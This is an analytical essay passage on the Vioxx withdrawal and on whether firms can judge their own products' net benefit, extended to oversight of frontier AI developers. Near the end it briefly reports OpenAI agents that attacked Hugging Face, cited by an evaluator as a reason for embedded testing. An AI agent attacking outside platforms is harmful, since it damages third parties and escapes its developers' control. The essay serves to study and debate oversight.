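Merck also sponsored APPROVe, a trial of whether Vioxx could stop bowel growths from coming back. It compared the drug with a placebo, so naproxen could not explain any difference. Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005), in *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, report that 1,287 people took 25 milligrams of Vioxx a day and 1,299 took the placebo. Serious clotting events, such as heart attacks and strokes, affected 46 people on Vioxx and 26 on the placebo, or 1.50 and 0.78 per 100 patients a year. There were 21 heart attacks on Vioxx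 and 9 on the placebo. Ten people died in each group.

The trial ended about two months early, and on September 30, 2004, Merck withdrew Vioxx worldwide. The drug had brought in $2.5 billion the year before, according to CMAJ (2004). Claire Bombardier, who had led VIGOR, called the decision "pretty honourable and gutsy." She had just served on a group advising Merck, and many of its members wanted to keep the drug available because they thought patients needed a choice of painkillers.

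Merck said the added risk appeared only after 18 months of treatment. During the first 18 months, 22 people on Vioxx and 20 on the placebo had clotting events, compared with 24 and 6 afterwards. But about two-thirds of the widening gap came from a fall in the placebo group's rate, and only a third from a rise in the Vioxx group's. With so few events, the apparent safe period could easily be due to chance. In VIGOR, the two groups began to diverge within about a month.

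Comparing Vioxx with a placebo also changed the result for the stomach. HCPLive reports that in APPROVe, Vioxx reduced the bowel growths but caused serious digestive side effects as well as clots. Vioxx was gentler on the stomach than naproxen but harsher than taking no painkiller. A claim that Vioxx "prevents bleeds" is therefore true only for people who would otherwise take an older drug.

### How early the risk could be seen

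Jüni and colleagues combined 18 trials of Vioxx in people with arthritis or back pain to find out when the danger had become detectable. They added the trials one at a time, in the order their safety data became available, and recalculated the risk of a heart attack at each step. By the end of 2000, there had been 52 heart attacks among 20,742 patients. Patients on Vioxx had 2.3 times the risk of those on other painkillers or a placebo, with a plausible range from 1.2 to 4.3. The researchers concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier.

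Their evidence was strongest for the comparison with naproxen. VIGOR accounted for 24 of the 52 heart attacks. In the placebo-controlled trials, the risk was almost the same with Vioxx as with placebo, but those trials had too few heart attacks to show that the drug was safe. The researchers also found no clear sign that the risk depended on the comparison treatment. So by 2000 there was good evidence that Vioxx was worse for the heart than naproxen, and much weaker evidence that it was worse than placebo. That already justified a prominent warning, a trial designed to test the drug's effect on the heart, and keeping Vioxx away from most people who could take naproxen safely.

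### Graham's estimate

David Graham, a safety researcher at the FDA, estimated how much harm Vioxx had done across the United States. He and his colleagues first studied the records of about 1.4 million people who had taken painkillers through a Californian health plan (Graham, Campen and colleagues, 2005, *Risk of acute myocardial infarction and sudden cardiac death*). Patients taking Vioxx had 59 percent higher odds of serious heart disease than patients taking Celebrex, another COX-2 drug. Naproxen did not protect against serious heart disease.

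For the national estimate, the researchers started with 106.7 million Vioxx prescriptions, about 18 percent of them for high doses. They assumed that a high dose multiplied the risk of serious heart disease by five, as in VIGOR, and that a standard dose doubled it, as in APPROVe. Without Vioxx, 8 to 12 of every 1,000 such patients would have a heart attack each year, so a standard dose would cause that many extra cases and a high dose about four times as many. The researchers estimated a total of 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases while the drug was on sale. HealthDay's *Study Blames Vioxx for Up to 140,000 Cases of Heart Disease* (2005) reported that up to 40 percent may have been fatal.

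The total depends heavily on the assumed risks. The fivefold figure came from a comparison with naproxen, but the calculation uses it as the increase over taking no painkiller. Estimates from the Californian records, which compared users with people who had stopped taking painkillers, were lower. They showed a threefold increase for high doses and a 23 percent increase for standard doses, though the latter could be due to chance. The same calculation with those numbers gives roughly 31,000 to 49,000 extra cases.

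Graham's figure is also not a net one, because he did not subtract the stomach complications that Vioxx prevented. His totals imply about 7.3 million years of treatment. At the rates in VIGOR, the patients would have had about 58,000 fewer serious stomach complications on Vioxx than on naproxen. The real reduction was probably smaller, because the patients in VIGOR were unusually prone to stomach trouble.

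### The sum for 1,000 patients

VIGOR gives the clearest comparison because it measured both effects in the same people. The table below uses its stomach results and the rates of clotting events in GPnotebook's *VIGOR study*. Those rates include events other than heart attacks.

| Events among 1,000 patients in one year | Naproxen | Vioxx | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious stomach complications | 14 | 6 | −8 |
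| Other stomach events, mainly ulcers | 31 | 15 | −16 |
| Serious clotting events | 7 | 17 | +10 |

Vioxx prevented 24 stomach events and caused 10 more clotting events, which sounds like a clear gain. But if only the serious stomach complications count, it prevented 8 and caused 10. To combine the three rows, let a clotting event count as 1, a serious stomach complication as *b* and a milder stomach event as *u*. Then

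net benefit = (8 × *b*) + (16 × *u*) − 10.

If a serious stomach complication is as bad as a clotting event, and a milder one a quarter as bad, the result is a net benefit of 2. If they are half as bad and a tenth as bad, the result is a net loss of 4.4. Both judgments are reasonable. A bleeding ulcer can kill, but most patients recover fully, whereas a heart attack or stroke often leaves lasting damage.

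The two dangers are also about equally common. In trials of five COX-2 drugs, Moore, Derry and McQuay's *Cyclo-oxygenase-2 selective inhibitors and nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (2007) counted 439 serious stomach complications in 49,006 patient-years and 948 serious cardiovascular events in 99,400, or about nine of each per 1,000 patients a year. In a later simulation of arthritis patients, Vioxx came out almost even with naproxen, gaining 0.2 years of healthy life per 1,000 patients over a year, or about ten weeks shared among all 1,000.

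#### Different patients, different answers

The average benefit of Vioxx can hide large differences between patients. *A Comparison of Cost Effectiveness Using Data from Randomized Trials* (2009) lists stomach event rates on older painkillers ranging from 9 to 45 per 1,000 patients a year, with the highest rate in the VIGOR trial. In pooled trials, Vioxx reduced the rate from about 19 to 7, preventing 11 events per 1,000 patients, compared with 24 in VIGOR.

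Heart risks varied even more. Most of the trials included few people with heart disease, but Jüni and colleagues cite a study of a Tennessee public health insurance program in which more than 40 percent of Vioxx users had a history of it. They calculated that Vioxx would cause one extra heart attack a year for every 556 people like those in the trials, and one for every 70 people like those in Tennessee.

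Suppose that Vioxx prevents 60 percent of serious stomach complications and doubles the risk of a clot. Among 1,000 people with past ulcers and healthy hearts, 40 might have a serious stomach complication on naproxen in a year, and 3 might have a clot. Vioxx would prevent 24 complications and cause 3 clots. Among 1,000 people with heart disease and healthy stomachs, 5 might have a complication on naproxen and 30 might have a clot, so Vioxx would prevent 3 complications and cause 30 clots. If both groups take the drug, it prevents 27 complications and causes 33 clots. If only the first group takes it, it still prevents 24 complications but causes only 3 clots. Similarly, a government could stop the spraying of cotton with DDT but continue the spraying of houses.

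Doctors could not always separate these groups, since an old man may have both a past ulcer and a weak heart. Aspirin might protect his heart, but it irritates the stomach. Karha and Topol point out that two drugs similar to Vioxx showed no stomach benefit in patients taking aspirin.

### An older painkiller with a stomach drug

Doctors had a better alternative to Vioxx than naproxen alone. They could prescribe naproxen with a drug such as omeprazole, which reduces stomach acid and helps prevent ulcers. VIGOR excluded people who took such drugs, so it compared Vioxx only with naproxen taken without them.

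Karha and Topol describe a trial of a similar combination in 287 people with arthritis who had already had a bleeding ulcer. Within six months, 6.4 percent of those given diclofenac, an older painkiller, with omeprazole had bled again, compared with 4.9 percent of those given Celebrex. The difference could be due to chance. The trial was too small to show that the two treatments were equally good, and it did not include Vioxx. Still, it suggests that an older painkiller with omeprazole could provide much of the stomach protection that people wanted from a COX-2 drug.

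If omeprazole reduced serious complications on naproxen from 14 to 6 per 1,000, as Vioxx did, Vioxx would lose its advantage on those complications but still have the 10 extra clotting events. Even if omeprazole worked slightly less well than that, taking it with naproxen would be the better choice for most patients. Vioxx would then be worth prescribing mainly to people who could not take the two drugs together or got no relief from them.

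Many users had less to gain from Vioxx. The Manila Times (2005) reported a study that found many of the people Vioxx harmed may not have needed it. The 2006 review *Nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), cyxlooxygenase-2 selective inhibitors (coxibs) and gastrointestinal harm* notes that in three large studies of ordinary practice, people on COX-2 drugs had more stomach risk factors than people on older painkillers. But a patient's risk can be above average and still be low. Even in VIGOR, 92 percent of the participants had never had an ulcer, bleed or similar stomach event.

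### The vote to let Vioxx return

In February 2005 the FDA asked a panel of outside advisers what to do about Vioxx and two other COX-2 drugs, Celebrex and Bextra. Many patients testified that only COX-2 drugs controlled their pain, according to the Center for Regulatory Effectiveness' *Open Public Hearing* (2005), and a few described heart attacks or other serious harm. The panel voted 17 to 15 to let Vioxx return, 17 to 13 to keep Bextra on sale and 31 to 1 to keep Celebrex. California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties* reports that ten of the advisers had past links to the drug industry, enough people to decide the votes on Vioxx and Bextra.

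The panel thought all three drugs endangered the heart but still wanted them on the market, which confused a doctor quoted by American Medical News (2005). The two opinions are compatible because a drug that is too dangerous for most patients can still be the best one for a few. The panel envisioned a limited return for Vioxx, according to Healio's *Merck stands by rofecoxib recall action* (2012), but Merck never brought it back.

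Later evidence partly supported the panel's narrow majority. In 2013 an international group, the Coxib and traditional NSAID Trialists' Collaboration, pooled hundreds of trials. For every 1,000 people who took a COX-2 drug for a year, about three more had a heart attack, a stroke or another major vascular event than if they had taken a placebo, and one of the three died. High doses of diclofenac were about as dangerous. Naproxen did not clearly increase these events, but it caused more stomach complications than the COX-2 drugs. Vioxx was therefore less unusual than its withdrawal made it seem, and some patients who switched to another painkiller may have gained little safety.

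Bextra left the market later in 2005. Celebrex stayed, but the FDA ordered its maker, Pfizer, to run a safety trial. An FDA committee reviewed the results from more than 24,000 patients and concluded that Celebrex was no riskier for the heart than ibuprofen or naproxen at the doses tested (Michigan Public, 2018).

### What patients knew

The risk of Vioxx fell on the people who took it, unlike the risk of asbestos, which also reached families who breathed the dust from a worker's clothes. Someone with severe arthritis, a history of ulcers and a healthy heart could reasonably have accepted the risk of taking Vioxx.

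But patients could accept the odds only if they knew about them. The VIGOR results came out in March 2000, and the published paper described the difference in heart attacks as a lower rate on naproxen. According to Topol's *Failing the Public Health* (2004), the FDA did not tell Merck to add precautions about the heart to the package insert until April 11, 2002. For two years, while Merck kept advertising the drug, a patient could read the whole insert without learning of the difference. A man with heart disease and a healthy stomach had good reason to refuse Vioxx but little chance of finding that out.

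Even without knowing whether Vioxx caused heart attacks, doctors could have warned patients in 2000 that people on a high dose had suffered about four times as many heart attacks as people on naproxen, and that nobody was sure why. Some patients would still have chosen Vioxx, including those for whom nothing else controlled the pain.

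## Whether a firm can judge its own product's net benefit

Merck knew more about Vioxx than any patient, doctor or regulator did, and it profited from selling the drug. Many manufacturers are in the same position. They have the best information for estimating a product's net benefit, but they have a conflict of interest because they lose money if they find no net benefit.

### The case for trusting the manufacturer

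A company knows how its product works and what its own tests found. *What have we learnt from Vioxx?* (Krumholz, Ross and colleagues, 2007) reports that some Merck scientists worried about the drug's effects on the heart from early in its development. Merck also paid for the trial that showed the danger most clearly, and it withdrew Vioxx without an order from the FDA. The threat of lawsuits and a damaged reputation gives a company some reason to be careful even when nobody is checking.

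Outside judges also make mistakes. Officials have a reason to be too cautious, since few people notice the deaths that delay causes. *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) tried to measure the error by weighing the harm of approving useless drugs against the harm of rejecting good ones. By the usual standard, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5 percent chance of passing its trial. The paper calculated that the FDA should accept a chance of about 24 to 28 percent for pancreatic cancer, which is usually fatal. For prostate cancer, the best figure was 1.2 to 1.5 percent, which means the usual standard was slightly too lenient.

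Governments can also be arbitrary. ARI (2026), an AI policy group, reports that the Trump administration regularly blocks the release of frontier models using criteria it has not specified.

These are good reasons to ask a company for its data and listen to its experts, but weaker reasons to let it judge its own product's net benefit, since it could give the same information to someone who doesn't profit from the product.

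### Self-serving judgment

A company can misjudge its product without lying. In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (1997), the economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein describe experiments based on a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. Pairs of students took the two sides and read the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating, each student guessed the judge's award, with a small bonus for a close guess. The students playing the motorcyclist still guessed about $14,500 more, on average, than those playing the driver.

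In a second experiment, some pairs learned their roles before reading the evidence and others only afterwards. The guesses within a pair differed by an average of $18,555 in the first group and $6,936 in the second, and 28 percent of pairs in the first group failed to settle, compared with 6 percent in the second. This suggests that people slant the evidence as they read it. A company's scientists, like the first group, know which side they are on before they read the results of a safety test.

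Warning the students about the bias did not help, apparently because they expected to find it only in their opponents. Asking them to list the weaknesses of their own case cut the gap from about $21,800 to $4,700. A company could do something similar at little expense by having some of its staff argue against a release.

The two economists also studied real pay disputes in Pennsylvania, asking teachers' unions and school boards which other districts were comparable to their own. Salaries in the districts the unions listed averaged about $700 more than in those the boards listed. A manufacturer can likewise choose a baseline that favors its product.

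### Who pays for a drug study

The size of the bias may be different in business, because the students were playing for a few dollars and companies have statisticians and review procedures. Drug research offers more direct evidence. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. It was a review for Cochrane, an organization that assesses medical evidence.

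Sponsored studies were 27 percent more likely than independent ones to find that the treatment worked and 34 percent more likely to reach a favorable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent studies found that a treatment worked, about 64 of every 100 sponsored studies would. Their conclusions also matched their results less often. The evidence on side effects was too limited to show whether sponsored and independent studies differed.

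*Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine* (Heres, Davis and colleagues, 2006) examined trials that compared newer schizophrenia drugs with one another. In 90 percent of the company-sponsored trials, the overall result favored the sponsor's drug. An innocent explanation, that companies mostly pay for trials of drugs they already expect to work, can't explain this pattern because the companies were testing the same drugs against one another.

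Sloppy methods don't seem to explain why sponsored studies favor the sponsor's product more often than other studies do. The Cochrane review found that sponsored studies were about as sound as the others on standard checks, and better at keeping patients and doctors from knowing who got which treatment. But a sponsor can still test its drug against a weak rival, give the rival at an unsuitable dose, or choose which results to publish. A regulator who checks only whether a company ran its trial properly would miss all of these.

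### Kehoe's laboratory

For four decades, the industry that sold lead paid for most of the research on its safety. According to Kovarik, Robert Kehoe, the Ethyl Corporation's medical director, was also a professor at the University of Cincinnati and director of the Kettering Laboratory. He taught that lead in the body was natural, that the body could cope with it, that it was harmless below a certain threshold, and that the public was far below that threshold.

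Kehoe had people eat or breathe measured amounts of lead for months, sometimes years, to find the threshold. He put it at 80 micrograms per deciliter of blood for adults and 60 for children, and doctors used these levels to diagnose lead poisoning until 1980. His figure for children was about 17 times the current US reference level of 3.5.

His measurements may have been accurate. But he looked for symptoms a doctor could detect in a physical examination, which would miss a small loss of IQ. He also used the wrong baseline, because he assumed the lead in modern people was natural. Clair Patterson, a geochemist at Caltech, discovered the error while trying to date the Earth. Lead from the air, from clothing and from his own hair kept contaminating his samples. In 1965 Patterson wrote that the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere held 1,000 times the natural amount of lead.

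Kehoe reviewed Patterson's article before publication. He thought the journal should print it so that other scientists could see its conclusions "faced and demolished." He told a 1966 Senate hearing that his own results were definitive and that nobody needed to consider alternatives to leaded gasoline. Patterson lost his research funding, and oil industry employees on a Caltech board pressed his dean to dismiss him. Ice cores and deep-sea sediments later confirmed Patterson's findings.

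A Public Health Service official called it extremely unusual in medicine for one small group to do all the research on a subject. Few people outside Kehoe's laboratory had the money to run studies, so the industry had little need to suppress unwelcome ones.

### How Merck presented the heart risk

Lawsuits over Vioxx made many of Merck's internal documents public. Krumholz and colleagues, who studied the documents at the request of people suing the company, describe a Merck-sponsored study from 1996–97. In healthy volunteers, Vioxx cut traces of prostacyclin, which helps prevent clots, by about half. The academic researchers had written that the drug decreased prostacyclin production throughout the body. At Merck's request, they changed this to say that COX-2 "may play a role" in producing prostacyclin.

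Berman's *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration* criticizes the published report of VIGOR, the trial in which Vioxx caused fewer stomach bleeds but more heart attacks than naproxen. The report gave the risk of stomach events on Vioxx relative to naproxen (0.5), but reversed the comparison for heart attacks, giving the risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx (0.2). The second figure means that heart attacks were about five times as common on Vioxx, though it looks as small and reassuring as the first.

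The report also left out three heart attacks among patients taking Vioxx. Including them raises the relative risk from 4.25 to 5. In a statement reported by MM&M, Merck replied that all three happened after a cutoff date set in advance, that they did not materially change the conclusions, and that it had told the FDA about them in 2000. Setting a cutoff in advance is normal and can prevent cheating, but the journal's editors objected in *Expression of Concern Reaffirmed* (2006) that this trial's cutoff for heart attacks came a month before its cutoff for stomach events. Merck had therefore counted the drug's main benefit for longer than its main harm.

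A more serious omission concerned trials of Vioxx in people with Alzheimer's disease or early signs of it. According to the review *Reporting bias in medical research*, in April 2001 Merck's own analysis of two trials showed significantly more deaths among patients taking the drug. Merck did not give this analysis to the FDA or publish it promptly, and the published papers called Vioxx "well tolerated."

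Merck has always denied misconduct. Writing for the company in *Merck's Actions Surrounding Vioxx*, Heinley (2006) called any suggestion that it had acted improperly "simply false" and said its marketing had described benefits and risks accurately. Merck's board also hired a law firm to investigate. The firm's lawyers and staff spent more than 53,000 hours, interviewed 115 people and concluded that senior managers had acted with integrity. In the Los Angeles Times article *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*, an outside lawyer said this conclusion "cannot possibly be surprising" coming from Merck's own counsel.

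Merck's critics also had interests, since some of them worked for the plaintiffs. Berman thinks Merck clearly knew about the risk and deliberately hid it. The documents show that the company slanted its presentation of the evidence, but it is less certain what its managers believed. Some may have sincerely thought that naproxen protected the heart, much as the students sincerely misjudged their lawsuit, but their sincerity would have made no difference to a patient deciding whether to take Vioxx.

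### When several firms can each decide

Even honest and unbiased firms can release harmful products too often. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. If any one of several firms can release a product that affects everyone, the most optimistic firm in practice makes the decision, and its estimate of the product's net benefit is likely to be too high.

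Suppose a product's true value to society is −1, so nobody should release it. Five firms each estimate the value independently, with errors that follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 2. A firm releases the product if its estimate is above zero, which requires an error of more than +1, or half a standard deviation. The chances are

- for one particular firm: about 31 percent
- for at least one of the five: 1 − 0.69^5 ≈ 84 percent.

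The result depends on who has to agree. The last column shows what happens if the true value is +1 and the product should be released.

| Rule for release | Chance of releasing a harmful product (−1) | Chance of releasing a useful product (+1) |
|---|---|---|
| Any one firm is in favor | 84% | 99.7% |
| Most of the five are in favor | 17% | 83% |
| The average estimate is positive | 13% | 87% |
| All five are in favor | 0.3% | 16% |

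The bottom row is a warning to regulators. If five agencies can each veto a product, they will usually block a useful one.

Real firms share much of their evidence, so their errors overlap, which lowers the chance that at least one releases the harmful product from 84 percent toward 31. Self-serving judgment raises that chance, to 97 percent if each firm's interest in selling adds 1 to its estimate. Averaging the estimates would then be no better than a coin toss, because it reduces random errors but not a bias that all five firms share.

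The example fits frontier AI quite well, because only a few companies build the most capable models and a catastrophe caused by one could harm everyone. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that "the defection of one company" could endanger the public even if most companies operated safely (quoted in Stanton (2026), *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). The defecting company need not be reckless, since it might just have made the largest honest mistake in estimating net benefit. A developer that wants to release a model when equally capable rivals are holding back should therefore lower its estimate of the model's net benefit.

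### How AI developers judge their own models

Frontier AI developers publish safety frameworks, which describe the dangerous abilities they test for and the precautions they promise to take. Some frameworks let the company weigh risks against other considerations. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) calls for considering a model's benefits along with its risks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable ones. OpenAI must first announce the change and conclude that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

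Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2026. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a leader of the rewrite says the old version gave the impression that Anthropic would pause under some conditions even if its rivals did not. Anthropic now publishes risk reports on its models. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI, considers it better to be honest about such limits than to make promises the company won't keep. But it points out that the risk reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself.

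A firm's judgment of its product's net benefit depends heavily on the baseline it uses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that Anthropic can make the overall risk from AI lower than it would be if the company didn't exist. He considers a halt to AI development neither feasible nor desirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. The comparison is fair if other companies would build the same systems just as soon, but Amodei also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risks very small. Also, if each of five developers assumes the other four would have caused a catastrophe anyway, none of them counts it against its own product.

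#### Who checks the result

Ball (2026) notes in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* that Amodei, in an earlier essay, wrote of Anthropic's reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit." Anthropic had already arranged for some outside checking in April 2026, when it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members own no stock in the company, the power to request outside reviews of risk reports and approve the reviewers. In October, a month after the essay, it also began giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

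METR has shown that it will disagree with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models in July was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In a companion report on how much AI is speeding up the company's research, METR says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

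Anthropic said it withheld the details because they could help other developers advance faster. This is plausible, and withholding them might reduce risk. METR could also tell readers what kind of evidence was missing. This arrangement is better than the 1920s contract that let General Motors approve the government's manuscripts on lead, but readers still have to take the most important evidence on trust.

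#### Amodei's proposals

In his November essay, Amodei wrote that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies "as a complete solution." According to Stanton, he proposed that the law require

- a risk assessment whenever a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally
- disclosure of serious incidents
- testing by government agencies or organizations they license, covering biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and other national security risks
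- evaluators inside every frontier company, with roughly the access of an employee.

Under Amodei's proposal, the government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. He wants a defined procedure for such decisions so that officials can't make them arbitrarily or in secret. He also proposed limits on how fast developers may use AI to improve AI.

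Evaluators embedded in a company can find problems that a test just before release would miss. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives the example of the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. That problem arose long before the final version that outsiders usually test. Apollo, which is preparing to do embedded evaluation itself, adds that some risks depend on how well a company monitors its models, and that nobody can learn this from the model alone.

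### What an independent judgment needs

An outside judge needs the company's data, including results the company would rather not publish. The FDA could not act on the Alzheimer's analysis because Merck had not sent it to the agency.

Whoever judges a product's net benefit also needs the power to stop its release, or at least to impose conditions on it. Until 2007 the FDA could withdraw a drug from sale but had to negotiate the wording of its label with the manufacturer, which helps explain why the Vioxx warning took two years. Legal power is useless without enough skilled staff. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that a rule requiring government tests before release would be only as strong as CAISI, the US government's AI testing center. The institute suggests that with roughly five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than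 a new industry of private assessors.

Finally, the judge should have no stake in sales, though this is hard to arrange. Berman reports that when the FDA asked ten outside experts about Vioxx in 2001, seven had interests in companies whose drugs they were reviewing. The journal that published the VIGOR trial sold 929,000 reprints of the article, mostly to Merck.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially. But Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announces that the company and Accenture, a consulting firm, each expect to invest at least $1 billion in embedded evaluation over five years. Accenture also earns money by helping clients adopt AI. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled way to fund independent evaluation. One solution would be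 a compulsory fee on all developers, with a public body assigning evaluators to them.

| Judge | Access to data | Power to stop sales | Stake in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kehoe's laboratory | Good | None | Large |
| FDA and its advisers on Vioxx, 2001 | Incomplete | Yes | Several advisers had ties to drug companies |
| METR at Anthropic, 2026 | Employee-like | None | No shares |
| Government testing as Amodei proposes | Depends on the law | Yes | None in sales |

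Even the last arrangement would examine only half of a net social benefit claim, because the tests Amodei lists all concern risks. To decide whether a risk was acceptable, an agency would also want to know what the public would lose by waiting, and for that it would still depend on the developers' own forecasts.

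## What AI developers promise and what has been delivered

The benefits AI developers forecast are mostly medical. Leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have predicted great progress against disease, and some expect an end to most major diseases within about a decade. AI has not yet cured any disease, but it has improved breast cancer screening and hurricane forecasts, solved famous mathematical problems and helped design a drug that may soon reach patients.

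### The promises

The most detailed forecast is Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, which predicts that AI will compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. Those 5 to 10 years start when "powerful AI" arrives, which Amodei thought could happen as early as 2026. He defined powerful AI as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies. He called his predictions guesses about a world in which everything goes right.

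He expected this progress to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, cure most mental illness and perhaps double the human lifespan to 150 years. He thought deaths from cancer could fall by 95 percent or more, though some rare cancers might persist. He also thought doctors might learn to prevent Alzheimer's disease but still struggle to reverse existing damage.

The cancer figure goes further than the trend he cites. Death rates from cancer had been falling by about 2 percent a year. If that continued, the share of today's death rate remaining would be

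- after 50 years: 0.98^50 ≈ 36 percent
- after 100 years: 0.98^100 ≈ 13 percent.

Compressing 50 to 100 years of progress at that pace would cut the death rate by 64 to 87 percent. A 95 percent cut would take almost 150 years at that rate, so Amodei must expect AI to do more than speed up the existing trend. Even the smaller cut would save millions of lives a year.

Amodei's later forecasts are firmer. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI "could cure most major diseases in the next 5–10 years" and create a world of abundance. On November 10, Anthropic released a 42-minute video for people thinking of buying its shares. In it, Amodei said that cancer, Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness "will be relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade." He now said "will" instead of "could," and no longer mentioned rare cancers or people who already have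 Alzheimer's. *Can AI cure cancer?* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a more careful letter to the same investors, in which Anthropic's founders wrote that AI would speed up medicine, "potentially curing" these diseases.

In 2024 Amodei explained why he had said little about AI's benefits. He thought AI companies that dwelt on them could sound like propagandists, and that spending too much time promoting your own interests was "bad for your soul".

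Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, told a Wall Street Journal conference in November 2026 that people would see "real significant strides" in curing diseases over the next 12 to 18 months, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026). He also thought death could become a choice. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has suggested that AI could cut drug development from about ten years to months or even weeks. He has also spoken of an "end of disease" within the next decade, according to Shrivastav's *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*.

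### Forecasts and reasons

Not all of these forecasts are net social benefit claims. In these remarks, Brockman and Hassabis described what AI might do without asking anyone to accept a danger in exchange. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came closer to making such a claim in his 2025 essay *Abundant Intelligence*. He suggested that ten gigawatts of computing power might be enough to cure cancer or to tutor every student on Earth, and argued that companies should build more data centers so that nobody has to choose between the two. He did not argue for accepting a risk of catastrophe.

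Amodei uses a net benefit claim to justify building AI. In September he wrote that not building it "deprives humanity of benefits," and in November he listed "great benefits" among his reasons for opposing a halt. He also argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first, an argument that would apply even if the benefits were small.

In 2024 he had used the benefits to argue for caution, writing that he focused on risks because they were the only thing standing between people and a very good future. The prospect of a cure for cancer can be used to argue for speed, because patients are dying, or for caution, because a catastrophe would also prevent the cure.

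In the investor video, Amodei said that the company that "gets the risks right" would also have the "license to operate that society trusts," according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). *AI giants lean into health care to stall public backlash* (Bettelheim, 2026) describes AI companies' interest in medicine as an attempt to repair their image while people blame them for high electricity bills. That motive is a reason to check the promises, but it doesn't make them false.

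### Can medicine move that fast?

Karl Lauterbach, a former German health minister, called it impossible to cure cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years. *Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects replies from the many doctors and drug executives who agreed. Dave Ricks, Eli Lilly's CEO, wrote that "the map of biology is still largely a blank page" and that randomized trials in people take the most time. He expects AI to bring steady, incremental progress. Eric Topol, the cardiologist who criticized Merck over Vioxx, also called the goal impossible, though he is very optimistic about AI in health care.

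"Less than a decade" from November 2026 means before the end of 2036. Rich Law, another critic, says a drug needs five to eight years of testing in people, so the cures would have to enter trials between about 2028 and 2031, and the first candidates would have to work. Nicolas Kirchuk, the head of a cancer drug company, made a similar point. He hoped, more modestly, that advanced cancer could become a chronic disease that people live with, as many now live with HIV.

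*Anthropic CEO predicts AI could help cure major diseases within 10 years* (Ramesh, 2026) reports that Vertex Pharmaceuticals tried about 50 AI companies on a database of 10,000 drug compounds, and that none independently produced a working drug. Jeff Leiden, Vertex's executive chairman, cited this result in response to a claim that AI could cure 90 percent of diseases within seven years, which he called "complete BS." His evidence is useful but limited. An AI system that helped chemists find a drug two years sooner would save lives even if it couldn't produce one independently, and results from past systems don't settle what later ones will do. Drug executives also have a stake in the answer, because Anthropic has started its own drug discovery program and may compete with them.

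Amodei had answered the objection about trials in 2024. He argued that trials are slow mostly because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life and has serious side effects, so researchers need a huge trial to tell whether it helps. A drug that works very well needs far fewer patients. As a rough rule, each half of a trial needs about

16 ÷ *d*² patients,

where *d* is the drug's effect divided by the usual spread between patients. A weak drug with a *d* of 0.2 needs 400 patients in each half. A very strong one with a *d* of 1 needs only 16.

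This is a good argument about proving that a drug works, but not about proving that it's safe. In the APPROVe trial, Vioxx caused about 0.7 extra clotting events per 100 patients a year. If only 16 people had taken it for a year, the expected number of extra events would have been about a tenth of one, and researchers would almost certainly have missed the danger. People may accept an unknown risk like that from a drug that cures a fatal cancer, but they have less reason to accept it from one that healthy people take for decades to prevent Alzheimer's.

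Amodei's example of speed is the mRNA Covid vaccines, which regulators authorized in about nine months. Their trials had tens of thousands of volunteers and finished quickly because the virus was infecting so many people. A trial of a drug meant to prevent Alzheimer's has to wait for some participants to develop the disease. Amodei acknowledges this problem for drugs against aging, and hopes AI will produce cell experiments and simulations good enough to replace some of the testing.

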